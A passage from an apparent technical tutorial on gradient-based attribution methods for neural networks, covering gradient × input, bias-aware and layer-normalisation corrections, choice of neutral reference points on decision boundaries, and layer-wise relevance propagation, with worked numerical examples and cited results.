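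SmoothTaylor also does not satisfy completeness exactly. Its derivation assumes that f(z) is close to f(x), which leaves almost no change in output for the attributions to add up to. The paper suggests that points where the predicted class switches would be better reference points for a classifier, but warns that such points may be too far from x for a linear estimate if they come from the training data.

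### When one gradient is enough

For some networks, gradient × input has no remainder at all. A function is positively homogeneous of degree k if multiplying its input by any t > 0 multiplies its output by tᵏ:

f(tx) = tᵏ·f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to t gives ∇f(tx)·x = k·tᵏ⁻¹·f(x). Setting t = 1 gives Euler's theorem:

∇f(x)·x = k·f(x)

The left-hand side is the sum of the gradient × input attributions. If the function has degree one, this sum equals the output. A continuous function of degree one is zero at the origin, so the sum also equals the change in output from a zero input.

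ReLU networks without biases have degree one. Doubling the input doubles every weighted sum in the first layer, and ReLU and all later layers preserve the doubling. No unit switches on or off between zero and the input, so the gradient is the same along that whole line. Without its bias, the neuron above becomes max(0, 2x₁ + x₂). At (1, 1) its output is 3, and the attributions (2, 1) also add up to 3.

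For a bias-free ReLU network with a zero reference, only the sum of the attributions is guaranteed to match the true change in output. For example, the neuron max(0, x₁ − x₂) outputs 2 at (3, 1), and its attributions are (3, −1). Setting x₁ alone to zero lowers the output by 2, not 3, because the ReLU outputs zero once x₁ falls below x₂.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that gradient × input equals integrated gradients with a zero reference for bias-free networks that satisfy f(tx) = t·f(x). The gradient at tx is then the same as at x, so averaging it along the line from zero to x leaves it unchanged. If instead f(tx) = tᵏ·f(x), integrated gradients equals gradient × input divided by k. To see what is lost by removing the biases, they trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without them. They also measured the average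 relative difference between gradient × input and integrated gradients.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Difference from integrated gradients, with biases | Difference, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Accuracy falls by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The differences that remain without biases come from approximating integrated gradients numerically.

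Hesse and colleagues tested the maps by blurring the least important parts of each image first and tracking the class score, which should stay high if the map is good. On the bias-free AlexNet, gradient × input scored 7.38 with one gradient per image, the same as integrated gradients with 128. The plain gradient scored 3.87 and a random map 3.81. On the ordinary AlexNet, integrated gradients scored 7.57. Hesse and colleagues don't report gradient × input for that network, so the test doesn't show how much the biases worsen that method's maps.

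Saving time matters most when training needs a saliency map at every step, for example to penalise a network for relying on unwanted features. Hesse and colleagues estimate that training a ResNet-50 this way takes about 130 times as long with a sampled version of integrated gradients that uses 32 references.

Without biases, multiplying an image by a constant no longer changes the predicted class, which makes the network robust to low contrast. But an all-zero input always produces zero for every class. The equality also fixes the reference at zero, so features near zero get low attributions.

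### Accounting for the biases

Networks that keep their biases can still satisfy Euler's theorem if we count the biases as inputs. Multiplying the input and all the biases of a ReLU network by t multiplies the output by t, so

f(x) = ∇ₓf·x + ∇_b f·b

where b is the list of all biases. Srinivas and Fleuret call this decomposition the full gradient. For the neuron max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), the inputs contribute 2 and 1 and the bias contributes −1, for a total of 2.

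We can write the saturating unit as a − max(0, b − x), with biases a = 1 and b = 1. At x = 2 the ReLU is off, so a contributes 1, while b and x contribute nothing. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes gradient saturation in general as a case in which the bias term supplies a substantial part of the output.

Srinivas and Fleuret present the full gradient as a way to handle saturation without choosing a baseline. Sarpong and Commey argue that every additive attribution method needs a reference, explicitly or implicitly. For the full gradient, the reference is zero for both the inputs and the biases. Setting the biases to zero produces a different network, so the full gradient doesn't compare two inputs to the same network and can't be used to determine what the output would have been for another image.

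The relevant biases include more than the network's explicit bias parameters. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using running averages from training, also adds constants, which Srinivas and Fleuret found are often much larger than the explicit biases. For a smooth activation function, the difference between its output and its derivative times its input acts as another bias.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, for piecewise linear functions, a saliency map with one number per input feature cannot in general be both complete and determined solely by the linear function that applies at the input. The map has no entry for that linear function's constant term, so two functions with different outputs can have the same map. Bias-free networks avoid this problem because their constant term is always zero.

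For images, FullGrad combines gradient × input and the bias terms into one heatmap. A convolutional layer applies its bias at every position, so its bias terms form an image that can be resized and added. Before adding the maps, FullGrad takes absolute values and rescales each map to between 0 and 1, so the total no longer equals the output. It also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers.

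On ImageNet, Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that each method ranked lowest with black, and FullGrad's choices changed the output least. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, they removed the highest-ranked pixels and retrained the classifier, and FullGrad's choices lowered accuracy most. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients did better than FullGrad in the first kind of test. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect this is because the replaced pixels are black, like the digits' background. If so, the test favours methods whose reference matches the colour it uses to replace pixels.

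### Layer normalisation

Euler's theorem also predicts complete failure. If the output doesn't depend on the scale of the input, the degree is zero, and gradient × input adds up to zero whatever the output is. Layer normalisation, which transformers use throughout, has this property. It subtracts the mean μ of a vector from each entry and divides by the standard deviation:

LN(x)ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

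Here σ² is the variance of the entries, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For x = (3, 1), the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the output is (1, −1). Doubling x to (6, 2) gives the same output. With only two entries, the output is (1, −1) whenever the first is larger, so every derivative is zero if we ignore ε.

With three entries, the derivatives are not all zero, but the products still cancel. For x = (3, 2, 1), the first output is 1.225:

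| Gradient × input for the first output | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.612 | −0.816 | 0.204 | 0 |
| Denominator held constant | 2.449 | −0.816 | −0.408 | 1.225 |

The second row shows the correction that *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proposes. The cancellation comes from the denominator, which grows with the input and offsets the growth of the numerator. Treating the denominator as a constant on the backward pass makes the layer linear, and the attributions add up to the output again.

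Mehri and colleagues prove several results of this kind for attributions that include the bias terms. The attributions add up to the output for any network built from linear layers, ReLUs and skip connections, which covers the classical convolutional networks. They add up to twice the output when two components built from these layers are multiplied together, and to zero when one is divided by the other. Layer normalisation doesn't quite fit the division result because its denominator isn't such a component, so Mehri and colleagues prove separately that the sum approaches zero as ε does.

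Integrated gradients is complete here in theory, but its numerical approximation can fail to be. On the line from zero to (3, 1), the normalised vector jumps from (0, 0) to almost (1, −1) near zero and then barely changes. With ε = 0.00001 and 50 evenly spaced points, the computed attributions for the first output add up to about 0.03, but the true change is 1. Mehri and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of points, the computed sum approaches zero as ε does. A reference other than zero can avoid the jump. *IG-Lens* (2026) integrates through a language model's final normalisation layer starting from the mean hidden vector of the sequence, so its path generally doesn't start at zero.

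LibraGrad applies similar corrections to the other parts of a transformer. It holds attention weights constant, so that gradients flow only through the values being averaged, and also holds constant the gate in activation functions such as GELU. When two branches are multiplied, it halves the gradient through each. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same halving in language models, because otherwise every path through the product would be counted twice.

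These corrections don't change the network's output, but the map is no longer a first-order expansion of the network. It is gradient × input for a simplified network whose attention weights and denominators are fixed at their values for this input, so it omits the input's influence on them. The corrections also aren't unique. For a product, LibraGrad uses equal weights, but any two weights that add up to 1 would restore completeness.

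Mehri and colleagues tested the corrections on seven image transformers. The deletion score is higher when accuracy falls faster as the highest-ranked parts of an image are covered. The segmentation score measures how well the saliency map matches the object's outline. FullGrad+ adds up gradient × input at every layer, plus the bias terms.

| Method | Deletion, ordinary gradients | Deletion, corrected | Segmentation, ordinary gradients | Segmentation, corrected |
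|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 25.4 | – | 38.3 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 32.1 | – | 43.3 | – |
| Gradient × input | 30.7 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 67.9 |

Without the corrections, gradient × input outlines objects hardly better than a random map. Layer normalisation causes most of the problem. On one model, EVA2-S, FullGrad+ has a deletion score of 71.7 with all the corrections. Leaving out only the layer normalisation correction lowers the score to 49.9, close to the 48.0 for ordinary gradients, whereas leaving out the bias terms lowers it only to 71.5.

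Mehri and colleagues describe the improvement as universal, but their results include exceptions. On a set of medical X-rays, for example, the corrections lowered the deletion score of gradient × input from 25.5 to 21.6.

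## References at which the classifier is undecided

A reference can also be chosen by the classifier's output, rather than by its input values as zero is. This means finding an input on which the classifier is undecided and measuring the change in output from there.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, make the case for this choice. They consider a classifier with a single output f, where f(x) > 0 means that an image contains, say, a cat, and f(x) < 0 means that it doesn't. The decision flips at f(x) = 0, which they call the state of maximal uncertainty. They argue that an explanation of a classification should account for the difference from this state, so the reference should be a root point x₀, where f(x₀) = 0. They also take the gradient there, so the Taylor formula loses its constant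 term:

f(x) ≈ ∇f(x₀)·(x − x₀)

A positive attribution is evidence for a cat and a negative one is evidence against.

### Taking the gradient at the root

Bach and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on the gradient at the input. First, the gradient has no direct relationship to f(x), the value they want to explain. Second, it may point to a distant part of the decision boundary, or to a local optimum where f still has the same sign, rather than to a nearby root.

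The function f(x₁, x₂) = min(2x₁, 2) + x₂ − 0.5 shows the second problem. At the input (1.5, 0), f equals 1.5. The effect of x₁ has levelled off, so the gradient is (0, 1), and following it downhill leads to the root (1.5, −1.5). A closer root lies at (0.5, −0.5), where the gradient is (2, 1). With the closer root as the reference, the displacement is (1, 0.5):

| | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Sum |
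|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient at the root | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| True change | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The gradient at the root ranks the inputs correctly, but its attributions sum to a total that is off by 1 because it doesn't account for the flat part above x₁ = 1. The gradient at the input gives x₁ no attribution, and its total is also off by 1 because it doesn't account for the slope below x₁ = 1. Integrated gradients from the same root gives the exact result, (1, 0.5).

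The two reasons are stronger objections to sensitivity maps than to multiplying the gradient at the input by the displacement from a root, because once we have found a root by other means, it doesn't matter whether the gradient at the input points towards it.

### Finding a root

Bach and colleagues suggest finding roots with a line search between x and unlabelled images that the classifier puts on the other side of the boundary. If f is continuous, the line from x to each of these images must cross a root, which can be located by repeatedly halving the interval. For the function above, (−0.5, 0) is a suitable point, since f equals −1.5 there. Halving the line between it and (1.5, 0) reaches the root (0.25, 0) in three steps. The attributions are then (2.5, 0), and x₂ gets zero attribution only because the chosen point has the same value of x₂ as the input.

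Different candidates give different roots. Bach and colleagues propose keeping the root with the smallest remainder, or averaging over several with small remainders. *A Deep Learning Interpretable Classifier for Diabetic Retinopathy Disease Grading* (de la Torre, Valls and Puig, 2017) describes a variant that averages training images with scores near zero and uses the average as the reference. However, the average of several roots may not be a root. For example, the roots (0.5, −0.5) and (1.5, −1.5) average to (1, −1), where f equals 0.5. Averaging the maps instead of the points avoids this problem.

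The other option is to look for the root nearest to x, which should keep the remainder small. Montavon and colleagues pose this as minimising ‖ξ − x‖² over valid inputs ξ with f(ξ) = 0. Solving this problem takes many evaluations of the network and its gradient, and the search can fail because the problem is generally not convex. Because of this difficulty, they looked for roots of single neurons instead.

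Montavon and colleagues also interpret f(x₀) = 0 differently. Their f is never negative, and a value of zero means that the object is absent, not that the classifier is undecided. If f is smooth, a root is then a minimum, so the gradient there is zero and the map is blank. With a ReLU output, the gradient has to come from the active side of the border.

### What the nearest root changes

Montavon and colleagues define a good root as one that removes the object while deviating as little as possible from the original image. In their example, the root image blurs a building and leaves the trees and sky unchanged, so the displacement contains only the building. For real networks, removing the object and staying close to the original can conflict, because a very small change spread over all the pixels can also bring the score to zero.

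A linear score on a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the score is 10. Reaching the nearest root changes each value by 10/(150,528 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0066, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The root image looks identical to the original, so a person would still see the object in it.

Inputs like this are called adversarial examples, and researchers use the same algorithms to attack classifiers and to locate their decision boundaries. The expansion from such a root explains the effect of adding an invisible pattern but explains little about the object.

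If the nearest root x₀ is not at the edge of the valid range, the displacement x − x₀ is a positive multiple of the gradient at the root, so each attribution is proportional to a squared derivative and cannot be negative. Montavon and colleagues welcome this because they want maps without contradictory evidence. But such a map cannot show evidence against the class, which Bach and colleagues wanted negative values to represent.

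For a linear score, the map from the nearest root is the squared weights, rescaled to add up to f(x). In the earlier three-pixel example, 5x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ + 1 at (0, 8, 1), the contributions were 0, 8 and −2, but the nearest root gives attributions of 5.83, 0.23 and 0.93. This ranks the pixels in the same order as a sensitivity map, and the first pixel gets the most credit even though its value is zero.

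This root has a negative value for x₁, which is impossible if zero is the darkest a pixel can be. Requiring all values to be at least zero moves the root to (0, 6.6, 3.8) and changes the attributions to (0, 1.4, 5.6). x₃ now has the largest attribution, even though increasing it lowers the score. This is because the map shows the smallest change that would make the classifier undecided, and that change includes brightening x₃.

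### Zero scores and equal probabilities

For a classifier with one sigmoid output, p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), the score s is zero exactly when p is 0.5. Bach and colleagues therefore subtract 0.5 from probabilities, so that the result has the same roots as s. At a root, the gradient of p is a quarter of the gradient of s, so the two maps look the same apart from scale. The two expansions have different remainders, however. If s is linear and equals 4 at the input, its expansion is exact, but the expansion of p estimates a rise of 1 from the root when the true rise is 0.48.

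A softmax classifier has several scores, and a score of zero no longer means indecision. Take two inputs and three classes with the scores

z = (2x₁, 2x₂, 1)

At x = (2, 0) the scores are 4, 0 and 1, and the first class has a probability of 0.94. The nearest root of z₁ is (0, 0), where the scores are 0, 0 and 1 and the probabilities are about 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The third class is the most probable at this root, so the classifier isn't undecided there. The equal-class point is (0.5, 0.5), where each class has a probability of 1/3, but it isn't a root of z₁ because all three scores are 1.

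Subtracting 0.5 from the probability doesn't solve this either. With 1,000 classes, a class with a probability of 0.5 may be hundreds of times as likely as any other. Requiring p₁ = 1/3 in the three-class example is not enough, because the other two classes could have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.07.

The root of a single score is also arbitrary. Softmax ignores a constant added to every score, so the usual training loss, which depends only on the probabilities, does not determine it. But the constant moves the root:

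| Constant added to every score | Nearest root of the first score | p₁ at that root | Attributions at (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | (2, 0) | 0.94 | (0, 0) |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.21 | (4, 0) |
| 10 | (−5, 0) | 0.00001 | (14, 0) |

All three classifiers give the same probabilities for every input. In the first row, the input is a root, so the map is blank even though the classifier is 94% confident. The equal-class point is (0.5, 0.5) in every row.

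### Subtracting the mean score

Explaining a score minus the mean of all scores removes the constant, because it raises both by the same amount. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, attributes these centred scores for this reason, and points out that each set of probabilities corresponds to exactly one set of centred scores. In the three-class example, the centred score of the first class is

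z₁ − (z₁ + z₂ + z₃)/3 = (4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1)/3

The function equals 7/3 at the input (2, 0) and zero at the equal-class point (0.5, 0.5). Its gradient is (4/3, −2/3) and the displacement is (1.5, −0.5), so the attributions are (2, 1/3). They add up to 7/3, the difference between the function's values at the two points.

With the same reference, the uncentred score z₁ gives attributions of (3, 0). The second attribution is zero because z₁ does not depend on x₂. The centred score also includes the effect of x₂ being lower at the input than at the reference, which weakens the second class and makes the first more likely.

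We can also write the centred score as the average of the differences between z₁ and each class score, including z₁ itself. With the equal-class point as the reference, the attributions are (3, 1) for z₁ − z₂, (3, 0) for z₁ − z₃, and (0, 0) for z₁ − z₁. Their average is (2, 1/3).

All the centred scores are zero at an equal-class point, so a root of only one centred score is not necessarily an equal-class point. For example, the root of the centred first score nearest to (2, 0) is (0.6, 0.7). The first score equals the mean there, but the probabilities are about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, so the second class is the most probable.

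### A neutral baseline for tabular data

In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) call an output value neutral if a person's decision depends on whether the model's output is above or below it. For a lender who refuses applicants with a default risk above 10%, the neutral value would be 0.1. Izzo and colleagues use 0.5 in their experiments.

Many inputs produce the neutral value, so an added condition, meant to treat all features fairly, requires every feature to be equally far along its own distribution in the direction that raises the output. At a level p between 0 and 1, a feature with a positive weight is set to its p quantile, and one with a negative weight to its 1 − p quantile. As p rises from 0 to 1, the output rises continuously from its minimum to its maximum, so it must pass through the neutral value.

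For example, let the score be x₁ − x₂ − 6.5, with x₁ spread evenly between 0 and 10 and x₂ between 0 and 4. At level p, the features are 10p and 4(1 − p), so the score is 14p − 10.5. It is zero at p = 0.75, which gives a baseline of (7.5, 1), with the first feature at its 75th percentile and the second at its 25th.

This works for a single layer, where each feature has one weight. For deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues treat every neuron as a single-layer model and work backwards from the output, finding each neuron's neutral value. This needs a copy of each neuron for every neuron it feeds into, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, left the method out of their comparison because it covered only certain architectures and they found no open-source code.

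Izzo and colleagues tested the baseline with Shapley values, which average over orders as the Shapley–Shubik method does. They used 100 synthetic datasets, each with five independent features, and credit-card default data with 23 features. They compared the baseline with a zero baseline, the average input, the most distant observation, and a sample from the data.

One test removed features in order of importance and tracked the size of the log-odds, which is zero when the classifier is undecided. Only the neutral baseline brought it steadily down to zero on both kinds of data. Reaching zero is unsurprising, because the neutral baseline is chosen to have log-odds of zero.

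The other test replaced the most important features with their averages and retrained the model. Sampling from the data did best on the synthetic datasets, and the neutral baseline did best on the credit-card data. Izzo and colleagues conclude that the two methods rank features about equally well. The main reason to use the neutral baseline is therefore that its attributions add up to the distance from the decision threshold.

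### Moving a black image towards equal probabilities

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*, apply the equal-class condition to photographs. They argue that the output for a baseline image should amount to "I don't know". For VGG19, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this means a probability of 0.001 for each class.

A black image does not produce this output. Its probabilities range from 0.00001 to 0.076, with "matchstick" at the top, followed by "nematode" at 0.057 and "digital clock" at 0.03. (The paper also prints the maximum as 0.76, which must be a misprint, given the value for "matchstick".)

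Lerma and Lucas therefore adjust the pixels of the black image by gradient descent, leaving the network unchanged. Their loss has two parts:

loss = 0.9 × (distance of the output from uniform) + 0.1 × (distance of the image from black)

They got the best results when the first part was the largest amount by which any class exceeded its target of 0.001. The second part is the mean squared difference between the two images' pixels.

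| | Black image | Adjusted image |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 255 | 0 | −5.0 to 5.25 |
| Lowest class probability | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Highest class probability | 0.076 | 0.0036 |

The result still looks black, although some of its values are slightly below the valid range. It is much closer to a point where all classes are equally likely, but the most likely class is still 36 times as likely as the least likely one. The score gap between these two classes fell from about 8.9 to 3.6.

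Lerma and Lucas found that the change of baseline made minimal difference to the heatmaps for one photograph, apart from a slightly sharper map at one of the two layers they tried. They computed the heatmaps with their own path-integrated version of Grad-CAM, a method that works on a network's internal feature maps. One photograph is little evidence, but the result is plausible because each pixel of the reference changed by only about 2% of its range.

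The experiment also shows that an equal-class condition may do little to restrict the choice of reference. If an invisible change can make a black image nearly neutral, similar changes might do the same for a grey or white one. The optimisation stays close to its starting image, so the user still has to choose that image on other grounds.

### Searching between real examples

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, want a reference that also resembles the data. They define the optimal baseline for an input as the nearest point that lies both on the decision boundary and within the data distribution. Their algorithm, informed baseline search, handles two classes and works as follows:

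1. Start at a data point and compute the probability p of class 1.
2. Pick a random training example of the class that is currently losing.
3. Move towards it by a fraction |p − 0.5| of the distance, optionally reduced at later steps.
4. Repeat until p is close enough to 0.5.

At p = 0.9, for instance, the search moves 40% of the way to an example of class 0. The steps shrink as it approaches the boundary. The user runs the search many times and picks the boundary point nearest to the input.

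Every step moves towards a real example, so the search tends to reach the part of the boundary between the two classes. Morasso and colleagues checked this on four synthetic datasets against two existing tools, SplineCAM and DeepView. SplineCAM computes the boundary exactly but only in two dimensions, and DeepView projects data with more features onto a plane.

| Dataset | Features | Classifier accuracy | SplineCAM | DeepView |
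|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters per class | 2 | 97.9% | Same boundary | Agrees |
| Spiral | 2 | 99.5% | Same boundary | Fails to locate the boundary |
| Three features | 3 | 97.9% | Not applicable | Agrees |
| Simulated brain images | 5,290, of which 53 informative | 97.9% | Not applicable | Agrees |

Morasso and colleagues then compared integrated gradients from different baselines. In their examples, the nearest boundary point gives only positive attributions, while a distant one gives both positive and negative attributions. They consider the mixed attributions corrupted, because the path from a distant baseline can cross the boundary again and accumulate gradients from a part of it with a different orientation.

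The positive signs are weak evidence that the attributions are accurate, because they largely follow from choosing the nearest point, where the displacement is parallel to the gradient. Completeness also holds for a path that crosses the boundary several times, so the crossings alone do not make a map wrong. Morasso and colleagues advise looking at the average gradient and the displacement separately to recover the direction of each feature's effect.

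The tests show that the search finds the boundary, at least in two-dimensional cases where the exact answer is known, but not that its maps are better on real data. Morasso and colleagues say their main limitation is that they used only synthetic data and integrated gradients. With photographs, a point between two training examples may also look like a double exposure rather than a natural image.

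### Many neutral inputs

Requiring k classes to be equally likely imposes k − 1 equations on the input. With n input values, the solutions typically form a set of n − k + 1 dimensions. The three-class example has two inputs, so it has a single equal-class point. VGG19 has 150,528 inputs and 1,000 classes, so its solution set typically has 149,529 dimensions.

Adding a third input to the example shows the effect. If the scores are (2x₁ + x₃, 2x₂, 1), both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1) are equal-class points. For the input (2, 0, 0), the centred score of the first class has these attributions:

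| Reference | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 7/3 |
| (0, 0.5, 1) | 8/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 | 7/3 |

The function is linear, so both maps are exact. The equal-class condition fixes the total but leaves the shares open.

Hentschel (2026) proposes averaging integrated gradients over real inputs with nearly neutral outputs, giving more weight to those closest to neutral. This avoids relying on one synthetic point that may lie far from the data. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* shows how much the choice of reference can matter, using the function (x₁ − 1)² + x₂ with normally distributed inputs. A single neutral point in a sparsely populated area gives average attributions of 1.68 and −1.62, while 101 observed inputs near the neutral level give 0.62 and −0.56. Both pairs sum to 0.06.

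An accurate classifier is undecided on few real inputs. In Hentschel's test on small images of handwritten digits, the network is right 98.1% of the time, and the weighted reference set is equivalent to about 341 of the 1,257 training images. The network is unlikely to be undecided on that many, so although the reference is neutral on average, most of the individual images in it probably are not.

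### Undecided classifiers and absent evidence

A classifier can be undecided because the input contains no evidence for either class, or because it contains equally strong evidence for both. Suppose x₁ measures how much an image looks like a cat, x₂ how much it looks like a dog, and the score for cat over dog is x₁ − x₂. The score is zero at (0, 0), an image with neither animal, and at (5, 5), an image with both.

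The input (6, 1) has a score of 5. The reference (0, 0) gives attributions of (6, −1), so the cat features favour "cat" and the dog features count slightly against it. The reference (5, 5) gives (1, 4), so the main reason for the decision is that the image has fewer dog features than the reference. Both maps are correct, but only the first reference contains no evidence for either class.

Conversely, a classifier may be very confident about an input that lacks the relevant features. A good cat detector should give a photograph of an empty room a probability near 0, not 0.5. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* that a baseline in medicine should represent the absence of the relevant features. For a disease classifier, this suggests a healthy patient as the baseline rather than a borderline case.

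We therefore can't tell from uniform output alone whether a baseline has removed the evidence. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* notes that no theory existed for checking whether a baseline removes all signals from an input, and proposes a check based on the patterns of inputs a network has learned to use together.

### Unequal class frequencies and other questions

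Equal probabilities are also a strange default when some classes are rare. Hentschel defines the neutral prediction as the best constant prediction for someone who knows nothing about the case. For a classifier, this prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency.

The choice of reference can reverse the sign of an explanation. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and a model gives one patient a 20% probability of having it. In log-odds, the prediction is −1.39, a probability of 50% is 0, and the population rate is −4.60. Relative to 50%, the attributions add up to −1.39, so the patient's data appear to be evidence against the disease. Relative to the population rate, they add up to +3.21, because the patient's predicted risk is twenty times the average.

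Lerma and Lucas let the user replace the uniform target with another distribution. With roughly balanced classes, as in ImageNet, a target that matches the class frequencies is nearly uniform.

Hentschel notes that the decision boundary is the natural reference for explaining why a classifier chose "positive" rather than "negative", so the population rate is not always the right comparison either. For example, a bank customer who asks why an application failed wants to know what separates it from a successful one, regardless of the average approval rate.

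With more than two classes, each pair of classes has its own boundary, made up of the inputs where those two tie for first place. In the three-class example, the boundary point between the first two classes nearest to (2, 0) is (1, 1). With that point as the reference, z₁ − z₂ has attributions (2, 2). The nearest boundary point between the first and third classes is (0.5, 0), which gives z₁ − z₃ attributions of (3, 0). So x₁ and x₂ contribute equally to the first class's lead over the second, but only x₁ contributes to its lead over the third.

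## Layer-wise relevance propagation as a chain of Taylor expansions

A root point is hard to find for a whole network but easy to find for a single neuron. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network one layer at a time, so it only has to explain single neurons. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 as an alternative to Taylor expansion that needs no point other than the input image. But later work showed that most LRP rules are first-order Taylor expansions, with a separate reference point for each neuron.

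### The propagation procedure

In LRP, a neuron's attribution is its relevance. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the input through the network and record every activation.
2. Set the relevance of the chosen class's output neuron to its score, and that of the other output neurons to zero.
3. Split each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it.
4. Add up what each of those lower neurons receives.
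5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 down to the pixels.

The rules differ only in how they do step 3. Suppose neuron j receives activations aᵢ through weights wᵢⱼ. It computes zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where Σᵢ means the sum over its inputs, and outputs max(0, zⱼ). The basic rule splits its relevance Rⱼ in proportion to what each input contributed:

relevance sent from j to i = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

For example, a network could compute the score f = 2h₁ + h₂ from the hidden neurons h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, 3x₂ − x₁). At (1, 1), both hidden neurons output 2, so the score is 6. The relevance of each hidden neuron is its contribution to the score, which is 4 for h₁ and 2 for h₂. The inputs contribute equally to h₁, so it passes 2 back to each. x₁ contributes −1 to h₂ and x₂ contributes 3, and h₂ passes the same amounts back to them.

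| | Relevance | Sent to x₁ | Sent to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| h₂ | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The relevances add up to 6 in every layer because the conservation rule requires the amounts a neuron sends down to add up to its own relevance. This is completeness applied at every layer. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compare the rule to Kirchhoff's law for electrical circuits, by which the current flowing into a node equals the current flowing out.

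Under the basic rule, a bias breaks conservation because it takes a share of the relevance that no input receives. Bach and colleagues show that the inputs receive a total of Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ). For example, the neuron max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1) has a relevance of 2 but passes 3 to its inputs.

Conservation alone only weakly constrains how to split the relevance. As Montavon and colleagues point out, a map that gives every pixel the same share satisfies it, and so does one that gives all the relevance to the first pixel. The proportional split is plausible but needs a separate justification.

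### One expansion per neuron

Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues proposed in 2015, supplies that justification by making a first-order expansion at each neuron.

In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) describe several difficulties with a single expansion of the whole network. Some neurons respond to only a few inputs and others to many, so the output mixes local and global effects that one linear function cannot capture. The gradient is also unstable. When they fed a network successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. Finally, the nearest root is often an adversarial example.

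A ReLU neuron is linear wherever it is active, so its roots have a simple formula, and a first-order expansion around a root gives the neuron's output at the input with no remainder.

To derive the formula, take an active neuron with weights w, bias b ≤ 0 and output R = w·x + b. Start at the input x and step back along some direction v:

x̃ = x − t·v

The neuron's output reaches zero when w·x − t(w·v) + b = 0, which gives t = R/(w·v). The displacement from the root x̃ to the input is t·v, and the gradient on the active side is w. The first-order term for input i is therefore

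Rᵢ = wᵢ · t · vᵢ = (vᵢwᵢ / Σ vw) · R

where Σ vw stands for the sum of these products over all inputs. The terms add up to R exactly, even with a bias, because the bias affects only how far away the root is. To choose a propagation rule is thus to choose a direction in which to look for the root.

The condition b ≤ 0 ensures that a root exists. The neuron max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ + 1), whose bias is positive, has no root among non-negative inputs because its output there is at least 1. Montavon and colleagues therefore advise training networks with zero or negative biases. For existing networks, their 2015 paper treats a positive bias as an extra input that can receive relevance.

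### The w² and z⁺ rules

The nearest root lies in the direction of the gradient, so v = w. Each input then receives a share proportional to its squared weight, which gives the w² rule:

Rᵢ = (wᵢ² / Σ w²) · R

For max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) at the input (1, 1), the squared weights are 4 and 1. Subtracting 2/5 of the weight vector (2, 1) from the input gives the root (0.2, 0.6), and the relevances are (1.6, 0.4).

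The split ignores the input values. At (0, 3) the same neuron also outputs 2, and the w² rule again gives (1.6, 0.4), although x₁ is zero. The root is now (−0.8, 2.6). If the inputs come from other ReLUs, this root is impossible because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The w² rule is therefore suitable only for a first layer whose inputs can take any real value.

For the other layers, Montavon and colleagues look for a root with non-negative inputs. They step back only along inputs with positive weights, in proportion to their activations, so vᵢ = aᵢ if wᵢ > 0 and vᵢ = 0 otherwise. Going all the way would set those inputs to zero and leave only negative contributions and a non-positive bias, which turn the neuron off. There must be a root on the way. With wᵢ⁺ for the positive part of the weight, this is the z⁺ rule:

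Rᵢ = (aᵢwᵢ⁺ / Σ aw⁺) · R

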